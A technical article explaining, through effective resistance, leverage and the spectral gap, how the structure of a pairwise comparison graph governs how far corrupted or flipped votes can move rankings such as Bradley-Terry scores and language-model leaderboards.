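# How the structure of a comparison graph affects a ranking's vulnerability to corrupted comparisons

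## What a comparison graph is and what counts as corrupting it

Many rankings start from pairwise comparisons. Chess players meet two at a time, and visitors to a leaderboard of language models read two answers to one prompt and vote for the better one. A ranking method then turns the wins and losses into a score for each item. Comparing every pair equally often is rarely practical, so some items have met directly, while others are linked only by a common opponent or a long chain of opponents. In the comparison graph, each node is an item, and an edge joins two items if they have been compared at least once. The graph's structure affects how accurate the scores are and how much somebody can change the ranking by tampering with a few comparisons.

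Two organisers each collect 150 votes comparing six items, A to F. Honest voters rank the items A, B, C, D, E, F, with equal steps between neighbours. One organiser spreads the votes evenly, with 10 on each of the 15 possible pairs. The other spends 140 votes on pairs within two groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the remaining 10 on C–D, the only pair linking the groups. In both designs, C beats D by 6 votes to 4. An attacker then rewrites the six votes that C won, so that D wins 10–0. The scores below come from the least-squares method explained later, with A fixed at 1.0.

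| Item | Honest score, both designs | After the attack, all pairs compared | After the attack, two linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

When all pairs are compared, C and D swap places and the rest of the ranking stays the same, because an item's score is its average result against all the other items and one pair is a small part of that average. With two groups, C–D is the only comparison between them, so D, E and F all rise by 1.2. F, the weakest item, finishes above A, the strongest, although the attacker changed no votes involving either of them.

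### Votes, pairs and the Laplacian

A vote is one recorded comparison between two items, and a pair is an edge of the comparison graph together with all its votes. The evenly spread design has 15 pairs and the two-group design has 7. To calculate with such a graph, one writes it as a matrix called the Laplacian, with a row and a column for each item. The diagonal holds the number of votes each item took part in. Every other entry is minus the number of votes between the two items, or zero if nobody compared them. For three items, with $w_{AB}$ for the votes between A and B, it looks like this:

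$$L=\begin{pmatrix} w_{AB}+w_{AC} & -w_{AB} & -w_{AC}\\ -w_{AB} & w_{AB}+w_{BC} & -w_{BC}\\ -w_{AC} & -w_{BC} & w_{AC}+w_{BC}\end{pmatrix}$$

With 10 votes on A–B, 10 on B–C and 20 on A–C, that becomes

$$L=\begin{pmatrix} 30 & -10 & -20\\ -10 & 20 & -10\\ -20 & -10 & 30\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row sums to zero because adding the same constant to all scores leaves their differences unchanged. For any list of scores $s$, the product $s^\top L s$ equals the sum over all pairs of the number of votes times the squared score difference. Papers differ in how they scale the matrix. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) divides the counts by the total number of votes, and other papers normalize by each item's own count, which changes what the eigenvalues mean. The matrix above uses plain vote counts, as does *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and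 Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026).

### Three ways to compute scores

Least squares works with average margins. A pair's average margin is one side's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of votes, so 6–4 gives 0.2 and 10–0 gives 1. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, look for scores $s$ whose differences come closest to the observed margins $m_{ij}$, with each pair counting in proportion to its votes:

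$$\min_s \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-m_{ij})^2$$

The solution satisfies $Ls=b$, where $b$ lists each item's wins minus its losses. Suppose that in the three-item graph A beats B 6–4, B beats C 6–4 and A beats C 12–8. All three margins are 0.2, and no scores can fit all three exactly, because the gap from A to C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The net wins are 6, 0 and −6, and the equation gives scores of 0.12, 0 and −0.12. This method, known as HodgeRank, is the easiest of the three to reason about because the scores depend linearly on the margins, so if an attacker doubles the change to a margin, the scores move twice as far.

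The Bradley-Terry model treats each vote as a biased coin toss in which item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$, so equal scores mean even odds and a gap of about 0.41 means 60%. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, but it requires more of the data than least squares does. According to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ford proved in 1957 that finite, unique scores exist exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has some item that beat an item in the other. In the two-group design, the estimated gap between C and D is the logarithm of the odds on that pair, which is 0.41 in the honest data. Had the attacker rewritten five votes, it would be −2.2. After all six are rewritten, no item in {A, B, C} has a win against {D, E, F}, so Ford's condition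 fails and the estimate goes to minus infinity.

Rank centrality (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) replaces the fitting with a random walk. In the vote-weighted version that Yang and Ma analyse, a walker on item $i$ moves to item $j$ with probability equal to the number of votes $j$ won against $i$, divided by a constant $d$ at least as large as any item's vote total, and otherwise stays put. The walk therefore drifts towards winners, and an item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run (the stationary distribution), or its logarithm. In the limit of many votes, the connection with Bradley-Terry is exact, because if the shares of time are proportional to $e^{s_i}$, the traffic from $i$ to $j$ equals the traffic back for every pair, and the shares don't change. In the attacked two-group data, a walker who crosses from C to D never returns, so A, B and C end with a share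 of zero.

In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that rank centrality's error was comparable to that of maximum likelihood, and Yang and Ma proved a single error bound for both methods. Those results concern honest votes with random noise, so they do not alone show that an attack would harm both methods equally.

All three methods need a connected graph, one in which some path of compared pairs leads from any item to any other. If nobody had compared C with D in the two-group design, adding 5 to the scores of D, E and F would not change the predicted result for any compared pair. There is then no basis for relating the two components, as Chen and Suh note in *Spectral MLE* (2015), crediting Ford. Software may still print a single ranking. A common remedy for missing or infinite estimates is a small penalty on large scores, and a quadratic penalty gives each component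 an average score of zero. The ranking then assumes that the two groups are equally good on average, which the votes do not show. A graph with a single pair linking the groups would have the same problem without that pair.

### From random error to deliberate error

Statisticians studied how the choice of pairs affects the error from ordinary chance in the votes long before anyone studied attackers. Negahban and colleagues bounded that error using the spectral gap, a number computed from the Laplacian's eigenvalues that measures how well connected the graph is. Shah and colleagues derived upper and lower limits for any method from the same eigenvalues. More recently, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) tied the error in each score difference to the effective resistance between the two items, which is the resistance between them if every compared pair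 is joined by a wire that conducts in proportion to its votes. Random error shrinks as votes accumulate, but deliberate errors may not. Work on adversarial errors began in earnest with *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), which set out when the true scores can still be recovered. An earlier paper by Suh, Tan and Zhao (2017) had considered hostile raters, but only ones who vote exactly opposite to honest raters. Explicit attacks followed, including those in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which steer least squares and rank centrality towards a ranking chosen in advance.

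### What the adversary may change

Corruption here means any change to the comparison data by someone who wants a different ranking, whether by flipping, deleting or adding votes. Papers measure it in different units and make different assumptions about who chooses which pairs get compared, so a tolerance of, say, 20% means little unless you know both.

The smallest unit of corruption is one vote, as in the six-item case. Usually the organiser picks the pairs, often before any votes come in, as Shah and colleagues assume. Someone who can only flip votes can't change which pairs are compared. Someone who can delete votes may be able to remove an edge, and someone who can add votes on pairs they choose can create one.

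Agarwal and colleagues measure corruption by the number of pairs changed. Each pair carries one number, the share of its votes that one side won, and the adversary may replace that number with any other. The adversary may also delete pairs or add new ones. It does not choose the original graph, but it knows the honest data and the true scores when it makes its changes. A corrupted pair counts the same whether it holds 10 votes or 10,000. This suits data where one source supplies all the comparisons between two items, but it is a poor fit for a public vote.

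*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) measures corruption by counting hostile raters. The organiser assigns raters to pairs before anyone votes. Hostile raters control only their own votes, but they know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can collude. Datar and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice that some pairs are wholly compromised and the rest clean. Counting corrupted pairs instead of hostile raters can make the same corruption look much larger. If 5% of raters are hostile and each pair gets 20 randomly assigned raters, about 64% of pairs contain at least one hostile vote.

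Their simulations had 200 items and 100 votes per pair. When about 30% of raters voted against the true order, plain rank centrality produced a ranking almost unrelated to that order. Their algorithm first discards raters whose votes deviate suspiciously, and its guarantee holds as long as hostile raters stay strictly below half and each pair gets enough votes. No algorithm can give such a guarantee at half, because if half the raters vote according to one set of scores and half according to another, no one can tell from the data which half is honest.

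In the mildest setting, every outcome is honest and the adversary only influences which pairs receive extra comparisons. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, let the adversary raise the chance that a pair gets compared, but never lower it. They note that this adversary need not be an attacker, and give the example of a study that adds new items halfway through, so that the old items have been compared with each other more often. Nobody there wants a different ranking, so it is not corruption in the sense used here, though the mathematics is the same. Yang and Ma also let the adversary see the first outcomes before choosing the extra pairs. If the final graph is well enough connected, both maximum likelihood and rank centrality keep an error bound that depends on that graph, and adding honest votes can never loosen the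 bound. An adversary who can only add honest comparisons is therefore much weaker than one who can dictate even a few outcomes.

### Three kinds of harm

It is easy to run together three things that can go wrong, and the six-item case pulls them apart.

Corrupted comparisons can move the scores that a particular method produces from particular data. The scores moved in both designs, but by different amounts. When one pair's comparisons change, the effective resistance between the two items governs how far the scores move. The spectral gap is a cruder summary for the whole graph.

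Corruption can also make the true ranking unrecoverable by any method. In the all-pairs design, the attack moved the scores, but 14 of the 15 pairs still agree perfectly with the original scores, so a method that looked for the inconsistent pair would find C–D and restore the honest order. In the two-group design, no method can do this, because the altered data are exactly what honest voters would have produced if D, E and F really were better. Agarwal and colleagues state the exact condition for recovery in terms of cuts, where a cut is all the pairs that join one group of items to the rest.

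After the attack on the two-group design, the false scores fit every margin exactly, so a check for inconsistency would find nothing. In the all-pairs design, the same six votes create contradictions. B beats C by 0.2 and D now beats C by 1.0, which together imply that D is 0.8 ahead of B, yet B beat D by 0.4. The Hodge decomposition of Jiang and colleagues separates these cases by splitting the margins into a gradient part that scores explain, a curl part made of inconsistent triangles, and a harmonic part made of longer inconsistent cycles. A check for inconsistency cannot detect corruption that lies wholly in the gradient part.

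Without random noise, invisible corruption is also unrecoverable. Suppose the altered margins exactly fit a false set of scores, and group the items by how much their scores changed. The gap between any two items in different groups has also changed, so the attacker must have altered every comparison between groups, leaving no honest evidence of the groups' relative standing. Visible corruption can be unrecoverable too. If three items are all compared with one another and an attacker falsifies one comparison, the three margins contradict each other. But dropping any one comparison leaves two that are consistent, so nothing shows which to drop.

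A contradiction doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues point out that preferences can really be cyclic, since majorities may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a even when no vote is false.

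## How far one corrupted comparison moves a score

In the six-item example, rewriting the same six votes moved the gap between C and D by 0.4 when the organiser had compared all pairs, and by 1.2 when C–D was the only link between two groups. For least-squares scores, an exact formula for the effect of a single vote gives both numbers.

### A flipped vote as an electric current

A vote on the pair (u, v) counts as +1 if u won and −1 if v won. The least-squares scores $s$ solve $Ls=b$, where $b$ lists each item's net wins. When an attacker flips one vote in u's favour, u's entry in $b$ rises by 2 and v's entry falls by 2. $L$ stays the same because it depends only on the number of votes on each pair.

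$L$ has no ordinary inverse, since adding a constant to every score leaves $Ls$ unchanged. Its pseudoinverse $L^+$ picks out the solution whose scores sum to zero. Write $e_u$ for the list with a 1 in u's place and zeros elsewhere. The scores then change by $2L^+(e_u-e_v)$, and the gap between any two items i and j changes by

$$\Delta(s_i-s_j)=2\,(e_i-e_j)^\top L^+(e_u-e_v).$$

A flip against u has the same effect with a minus sign. The effects of several flips add up, again because $L$ does not change.

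Electrical circuits obey the same equation. Replace each pair with a wire whose conductance, the reciprocal of its resistance, equals the pair's number of votes. If current enters and leaves the circuit at the items, the voltages $v$ solve $Lv=c$, where $c$ lists the current fed into each item. The scores are therefore the voltages that arise when each item receives its net wins as current. The list $L^+(e_u-e_v)$ holds the voltages that arise when one unit of current enters at u and leaves at v, and a flipped vote shifts the scores by twice those voltages. The voltage drop between u and v is their effective resistance:

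$$R(u,v)=(e_u-e_v)^\top L^+(e_u-e_v).$$

Suppose an attacker turns one of A's losses to B into a win in the three-item graph from the previous section, which has 10 votes on A–B, 10 on B–C and 20 on A–C. To find the effect, we send one unit of current in at A and out at B. The direct wire has a conductance of 10. The route through C has a resistance of 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15, so its conductance is about 6.7. The total conductance is 16.7, which makes $R(A,B)$ 0.06, with 0.6 of the current on the direct wire and 0.4 going through C. The voltage falls by 0.02 from A to C and by 0.04 from C to B. The scores move by twice these voltage differences, so A gains 0.12 on B and 0.04 on C, and C gains 0.08 on B although the attacker changed none of C's votes.

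Flipping a vote between u and v shifts the gap between their scores at least as much as it shifts any other gap. At every other item, the current flowing in equals the current flowing out, so the item's voltage is a weighted average of its neighbours' voltages. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged, so the highest voltage in the circuit is at u and the lowest is at v. Han and colleagues use this fact, the maximum principle, in their analysis of Bradley-Terry scores. It means that no gap can shift by more than $2R(u,v)$.

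$L^+$ is also symmetric, so the formula gives the same number if (i, j) and (u, v) trade places. A vote on A–B moves the gap between C and D exactly as far as a vote on C–D moves the gap between A and B. Applying the maximum principle to a current from i to j gives a limit of $2R(i,j)$, and both limits hold at once:

$$|\Delta(s_i-s_j)|\le 2\min\{R(u,v),\,R(i,j)\}.$$

If i leads j by $g$, each flip removes at most $2R(i,j)$ of the lead, so bringing the two level takes at least

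$$\frac{g}{2R(i,j)}$$

flipped votes, wherever in the graph the attacker places them. Overturning the order takes strictly more than this number.

In the previous section's all-pairs design, with 10 votes per pair, $R(C,D)$ is 1/30 and C leads D by 0.2. Flipping three C–D votes produces a tie and flipping a fourth puts D ahead, so the attacker who rewrote six votes needed only four.

The bound is exact when i and j have met directly and i won enough of those votes for the attacker to flip. Otherwise the attacker needs more flips. In that design, A leads F by 1.0 and the bound is 15 flips, but A–F has only 10 votes. Flipping all 10 removes two-thirds of the lead. Flips on A's or F's other pairs reduce it half as much, so a tie takes another 10, or 20 in total. In the two-group design, each flip on C–D takes 0.2 off A's lead over F, so five flips produce a tie.

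In a well-connected graph, one can estimate the resistance between two items from the number of comparisons each has. Han and colleagues consider graphs with at most one vote per pair and write $d_i$ for item i's number of comparisons. They show that $R(i,j)$ is at least $1/d_i+1/d_j$, minus a small correction if i and j were compared, and that it is close to this bound when the graph is well connected. In such a graph, two items with 50 comparisons each would have a resistance of about 0.04, so flipping one comparison could change the gap between their scores by no more than about 0.08.

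### Leverage

Resistance measures the effect of one vote. To measure the effect of corrupting a whole pair, multiply by its votes:

$$\ell_{uv}=w_{uv}\,R(u,v).$$

This is the pair's leverage. If an attacker changes the pair's average margin by $\delta$, u's net wins change by $w_{uv}\delta$ and the gap between the two fitted scores changes by $\ell_{uv}\delta$. The remaining $(1-\ell_{uv})\delta$ becomes misfit between the scores and the data. In the circuit, leverage is the share of a current from u to v that flows through the direct wire, which was 0.6 for A–B in the three-item graph.

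Doubling the votes on every pair halves every resistance but does not change any leverage. An attacker who flips a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a pair's votes, all in the same direction, changes the pair's margin by $2\varepsilon$ and its fitted gap by $2\varepsilon\ell_{uv}$, where $\ell_{uv}$ is the pair's leverage, regardless of how many votes the pair has.

The leverages in a connected graph always add up to the number of items minus one. This is Foster's theorem, from 1949. Apers, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Speedups for Sampling Random Spanning Trees*, give a proof that fits on one line:

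$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}R(i,j)=\mathrm{tr}\Big(\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top L^+\Big)=\mathrm{tr}(LL^+)=n-1.$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The sum inside the brackets is the Laplacian $L$, and $LL^+$ is a projection, so its trace equals its rank, which is $n-1$ for a connected graph. Jiang and colleagues also describe least-squares ranking as projecting the observed margins onto the margins that some set of scores could produce.

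By Foster's theorem, the average leverage is $(n-1)$ divided by the number of pairs. For a fixed number of items, an organiser can therefore lower the average only by comparing more pairs, not by collecting more votes on the same pairs. A star or any other tree has $n-1$ pairs, so each of them has leverage 1.

Foster's theorem can also be proved with spanning trees. A spanning tree is a set of $n-1$ pairs that links all the items without forming a cycle. If one is drawn at random, with probability proportional to the product of its pairs' vote counts, the chance that it contains a given pair is that pair's leverage. Durfee, Peebles and colleagues (2017), in *Determinant-Preserving Sparsification of SDDM Matrices*, derive this by writing the effective resistance between two items as a ratio. The numerator is the sum of these products over all spanning trees of the graph with the two items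 merged, and the denominator is the same sum for the original graph. Every tree contains $n-1$ pairs, so the leverages add up to $n-1$.

The spanning-tree interpretation also explains why leverage lies between 0 and 1, and when it reaches 1. If removing a pair disconnects the graph, the pair is a bridge, so every spanning tree contains it and its leverage is 1. Otherwise, at least one spanning tree avoids the pair, so the pair's leverage is below 1.

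*Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances* (Spielman and Srivastava, 2008) uses the same quantity, leverage, to thin out large graphs. It draws edges at random in proportion to leverage and reweights the ones it keeps. The rest of the graph connects a low-leverage pair well, which is why the method can usually drop it and why a false margin on it does little damage.

### Two designs with four votes per pair

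This example again uses six items, now with 4 votes on every pair the organiser compares. One design is the complete graph, with all 15 pairs. The other has two triangles, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, joined by the bridge C–D, for a total of 7 pairs.

In the complete graph, the direct wire between two items has conductance 4. There is also a two-step route through each of the other four items, with conductance 2 because it consists of two wires of conductance 4 in series. By symmetry those four items are at the same voltage, so no current flows between them and the routes are separate. Conductances in parallel add, so the total is 4 + 4 × 2 = 12. Two items in the same triangle have only one alternative route, so their total is 4 + 2 = 6. The two items joined by the bridge have no alternative route, so their total is 4.

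| | Any pair, complete graph | Pair inside a triangle | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective resistance | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Leverage | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Change in the pair's gap after one flipped vote | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Change after reversing the pair from 4–0 to 0–4 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

The values sum to 5 in both designs, as Foster's theorem requires, with 15 pairs at 1/3 in one and six pairs at 2/3 plus the bridge at 1 in the other. Each value also equals the fraction of spanning trees that contain the pair. In the two-triangle graph, each triangle has three spanning trees, and each of its pairs belongs to two of them. The whole graph has 3 × 3 = 9 spanning trees, all of which contain C–D.

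Reversing a whole pair changes individual scores as well as the gap between the two items, and these changes also differ between designs. In the complete graph, an item's score is its net wins divided by 24, so reversing A–B from 4–0 to 0–4 lowers A by 1/3, raises B by 1/3, and leaves every other score unchanged. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a generalization of this kind of scoring, the Borda count, to incomplete and uneven data.

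When the attacker reverses A–B in the two-triangle graph, the gap between A and B changes by 4/3. C's voltage is halfway between theirs, so A falls by 2/3 relative to C and B rises by 2/3. The gaps between C and each of D, E and F don't change because no current crosses the bridge. When the attacker reverses the bridge, all nine gaps between the triangles change by 2, the difference between a unanimous vote one way and a unanimous vote the other way. The gaps inside each triangle don't change.

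The complete design used 60 votes and the two triangles used 28, which exaggerates the difference in how far one flipped vote moves a gap. If the organiser spread 60 votes evenly over the seven pairs, the bridge would hold about 8.6 of them, and one flipped vote would move its gap by 0.23, modestly more than the 0.17 in the complete graph. Reversing the bridge would take the attacker about nine flips instead of four, but would still move every gap between the triangles by 2.

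An organiser can reduce an attacker's influence on a particular gap by adding one honest vote. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) study which question to ask next when a person compares options two at a time. They prove that, for a gap not yet compared directly, a direct comparison lowers the resistance more than any other new question would, from $R$ to $R/(1+R)$. Their formulas also cover repeated questions, each of which acts as another wire in parallel, so a fifth vote on the bridge would lower its resistance from 1/4 to 1/5. No added vote can raise any resistance, although a false vote can still push the scores the wrong way.

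### Deleting and adding votes

A deleted vote changes $L$ as well as $b$, so its effect depends on how surprising the vote was. Let $r$ be the vote's residual, meaning its outcome (+1 or −1) minus the current gap $s_u-s_v$. Each single vote is a wire of conductance 1, so its own leverage is $R(u,v)$. Deleting it changes the gap between u and v by

$$-\frac{R(u,v)\,r}{1-R(u,v)},$$

and adding a vote with residual $r$ changes the gap by $R(u,v)\,r/(1+R(u,v))$.

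Suppose C has beaten D 3–1 on the bridge, so the gap is 0.5. Flipping one of C's wins reduces the gap to 0. Deleting one of C's wins reduces it to 0.33, while deleting C's only loss increases it to 1. Deleting the loss moves the gap three times as far as deleting a win because the loss has a residual of −1.5 and each win has a residual of 0.5.

Statisticians who look for influential data often drop the denominator. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) write the influence of one data point in ordinary linear regression as a leverage-like term times a residual. They then test how well the sum of these influences estimates the effect of deleting many points together. The estimate can fail even without an adversary. One cause is a point with extremely high leverage and a very small residual. Another is masking, where several points matter a great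 deal together although each looks harmless alone.

Adding up the effects of single deletions can fail badly on a bridge with a 4–0 record. The scores fit all four votes perfectly, so every residual is zero and the formula correctly predicts that deleting any one vote changes nothing. The four predictions also sum to zero, but deleting all four votes disconnects the graph and leaves the score gap between its two parts undefined. In tests by Huang, Burt and colleagues, the only method that never failed was a greedy search that deletes the most influential point, refits, and repeats. Flipped votes don't cause this problem in least squares, because their effects add exactly.

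### Bradley-Terry scores

Maximum likelihood in the Bradley-Terry model picks the scores at which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A flipped vote in u's favour gives u one more win and v one fewer. For small changes the scores respond like voltages again, with different conductances. If $p$ is the fitted chance that i beats j, the pair conducts

$$c_{ij}=w_{ij}\,p(1-p).$$

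Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, gives the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood, $H$, which is the Laplacian with these weights. One flipped vote then changes the gap between i and j by approximately $(e_i-e_j)^\top H^+(e_u-e_v)$. The factor of 2 disappears because this calculation counts wins, which change by 1, instead of net wins. Both limits from the maximum principle also apply to this approximation, with effective resistances calculated in the new circuit.

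A vote between two equally matched items has a conductance of 0.25. The conductance falls to 0.09 at 90–10 odds and to about 0.01 at 99–1 odds. Han and colleagues show that if the best and worst items are $\kappa$ apart in score, every vote has a conductance between $1/(4e^{\kappa})$ and 1/4.

Lopsided pairs therefore do little to stabilise a Bradley-Terry ranking, even when they contain many votes. Suppose a strong item has beaten a weak one 99–1, and no other comparisons link them. The pair has a conductance of 0.99, so flipping one vote moves the gap between their scores by approximately 1.01 on the log-odds scale. If the record had been 50–50, the gap would have moved by about 0.04. Now suppose a middling item has lost about 91–9 to the strong one and beaten the weak one by the same margin. Each of those pairs has a conductance of about 8.3, and the route through the middling item has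 a conductance of about 4.1. The direct pair's leverage falls to 0.19, and one flipped vote on it now moves the gap by about 0.19. Comparing both items with the middling one protects the gap better than collecting another hundred direct votes would.

The effect of deleting a vote scales with the vote's surprise, $1-p$, where $p$ is the fitted probability of the recorded outcome. For a lopsided pair, this factor is almost 1 for an upset and almost 0 for the expected result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to leaderboards of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, deleting two votes changed the top model, and both votes were upsets in which a leading model had lost to one ranked far below it. The method uses the approximation only to pick out suspicious votes, then deletes them and refits the ranking model,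 so any reversal it reports is real. It can still miss reversals, partly because of masking.

The approximation is least reliable where a single vote matters most. In the 99–1 example, flipping one of the strong item's wins makes the record 98–2 and changes the gap by 0.70, against a predicted 1.01. Flipping the single loss makes the record 100–0, and the estimate becomes infinite. These errors arise because the conductances depend on the scores, and both flips move the scores far enough to change the conductances. For deletions, the approximation also omits the denominator, which matters when one vote has high leverage. Huang and colleagues describe a one-step Newton approximation that includes a leverage term and is more accurate in such cases. This correction is not much use if an attacker changes a large share of the votes on a thin link, and refitting the model is then the only safe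 way to find the effect.

### Weighting by votes or by pairs

Some methods give every pair the same weight, however many votes it holds. Each wire then has conductance 1, and a flipped vote on a pair with $w$ votes changes that pair's margin by $2/w$. The effect on the gap between i and j is

$$\frac{2}{w_{uv}}\,(e_i-e_j)^\top L_1^+(e_u-e_v),$$

where $L_1$ is the Laplacian with a 1 for every compared pair in place of its votes.

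Equal weighting makes pairs with few comparisons especially vulnerable. Suppose all 15 pairs of six items have been compared, 14 of them 100 times each and A–B only once. Under vote weighting, the A–B wire conducts 1 and the four routes around it conduct 50 each, so flipping the single A–B vote changes the gap between their scores by 2/201, or about 0.01. Under equal weighting, the flip moves the pair's margin from +1 to −1 and its leverage is 1/3, so the gap changes by about 0.67, 67 times as much.

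Weighting by votes is also vulnerable when an attacker can add votes. Suppose every pair in a complete six-item graph is tied at 2–2, and an attacker adds 92 votes for B on A–B. With vote weighting, the pair's leverage rises from 1/3 to 96/104, or 0.92, and B moves 0.88 ahead of A. With equal weighting, the leverage stays at 1/3 and B's lead is 0.32. Equal weights therefore make more sense where someone can add many votes to one pair, and vote weights where a few careless or hostile votes might land on a pair that hardly anyone has judged.

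Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, estimate Bradley-Terry scores by taking the logarithm of each pair's win-loss ratio and fitting score differences to these logarithms by least squares. They give every pair equal weight. This is not a problem for pairs with few votes, because they assume the same number of votes on each pair, but it can be for lopsided pairs. Changing 50–50 to 49–51 moves the logarithm by 0.04, while changing 99–1 to 98–2 moves it by 0.70. The method also fails on a unanimous pair, whose logarithm is infinite, and Chen notes that this makes such methods unusable when pairs have few votes.

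### Chance errors and deliberate errors

Chance error also depends on effective resistance, but through its square root. In least squares, a vote coded as +1 or −1 has a variance of at most 1. If the votes are independent and scores can fit their expected margins, the estimated gap between $i$ and $j$ has a variance of at most $R(i,j)$, and so a standard error of at most $\sqrt{R(i,j)}$. Chance errors partly cancel, whereas an attacker's flips can all push the gap in the same direction.

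Hendrickx and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating item qualities, which are the exponentials of the scores, under the Bradley-Terry model. They put a unit resistor on each compared pair and collect $k$ votes per pair. Once $k$ is large enough, their method's relative error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\Omega_{\text{avg}}/k}$, where $\Omega_{\text{avg}}$ is the average resistance over all pairs of items and the constant depends on how unequal the items are. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this rate on any graph, apart from that constant and a logarithmic factor.

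The shape of the graph matters only through the resistance. If the organiser compares $n$ items only with their neighbours along a line, the error grows like $\sqrt{n}$. On a three-dimensional grid, it stays bounded as the grid grows. Simulations by Hendrickx and colleagues agree with this, and on random graphs of 100 items the error fell as $1/\sqrt{k}$ even for $k$ smaller than the theorem requires. According to Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, a 2020 follow-up by Hendrickx and the same two colleagues used weighted least squares and matched a lower bound for each individual instance up to constant factors.

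Chen extends the result to maximum likelihood and to individual gaps. With enough votes, the error in the gap between two items scales with the square root of the resistance between them in the Bradley-Terry circuit. Up to a factor and some smaller terms, this matches the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical lower limit on the error. The 2026 bound of Han and colleagues has the same leading term. Distance in the graph can matter little. If 10,000 items are arranged in a line and each is compared with the nearest 100 on either side, Chen's analysis implies that comparing the two ends is nearly as easy as comparing neighbours, because many parallel routes connect them.

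Collecting more votes protects against chance far better than against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the votes. In the all-pairs design with 10 votes per pair, C's lead of 0.2 over D is about one standard error, so chance alone could easily have reversed it. Flipping three of the 150 votes, or 2%, produces a tie. With 1,000 votes per pair, the same lead is about 11 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance, but a tie still takes flipping only 2% of the votes, now 300.

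## What the spectral gap measures and what it misses

Effective resistance is defined for a pair of items, so a ranking of 200 items has 19,900 resistances. The spectral gap summarizes the whole comparison graph in one number that bounds how far corrupted votes can move any score difference. But one badly connected item can determine the gap's value.

### Two versions of the gap

The smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is always 0, because $Ls=0$ when all scores are equal. The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is the ordinary spectral gap. It equals

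$$\lambda=\min_{v}\frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

where $v$ ranges over all lists of numbers, one per item, that sum to zero and are not all zero. The ratio is small when a list spreads the items apart but few votes join items with very different numbers. If the graph is disconnected, giving each component its own number makes the numerator zero, so $\lambda=0$.

In the complete graph on six items with 4 votes per pair, every list gives the same ratio, 6 × 4 = 24. For the two triangles joined by the bridge C–D, with 4 votes per compared pair, $\lambda$ is 1.75. The list that gives this minimum has positive numbers on one triangle and negative numbers on the other, so most of the numerator comes from the bridge's four votes.

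Giving the two triangles the same 60 votes as the complete graph would raise their gap only to 3.8. No design with 60 votes on six items has a gap above 24. Each vote adds 2 to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the five non-zero eigenvalues sum to 120, and the smallest, which is the gap, cannot exceed their average. By the same argument, which Shah and colleagues use to identify good designs, the gap for $N$ votes on $n$ items is at most $2N/(n-1)$.

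The normalized gap, $\mu$, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian after its $(i,j)$ entry is divided by $\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of votes item $i$ took part in. This weights each item by its votes, so the denominator in the formula above becomes $\sum_i d_iv_i^2$ and the list must satisfy $\sum_i d_iv_i=0$. The normalized gap is 1.2 for the complete graph and 0.20 for the two triangles. Doubling the votes on every pair doubles $\lambda$ but leaves $\mu$ unchanged, so $\mu$ depends only on how the votes are distributed.

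### How far k flipped votes can move a score difference

The largest eigenvalue of $L^+$ is $1/\lambda$, and the list $e_i-e_j$ has squared length 2. It follows that

$$R(i,j)=(e_i-e_j)^\top L^+(e_i-e_j)\le\frac{2}{\lambda}.$$

One flipped vote moves a least-squares score difference by at most twice a resistance, and the effects of several flips add up. If an attacker flips $k$ votes anywhere in the graph, every score difference therefore changes by at most

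$$\frac{4k}{\lambda}.$$

In the complete graph this bound is 1/6 per flip, and an attacker reaches it by flipping a vote between the two items. Erasing a lead of $g$ takes at least $g\lambda/4$ flips.

The bound is much less useful for the two triangles, where it allows a change of 2.3 per flip but the worst flip, on the bridge, moves the scores by only 0.5. In any graph, a flipped vote acts as a wire of conductance 1 between its two items, so the resistance between them is at most 1 and the flip changes no score difference by more than 2. The spectral bound therefore adds nothing when $\lambda$ is 2 or less.

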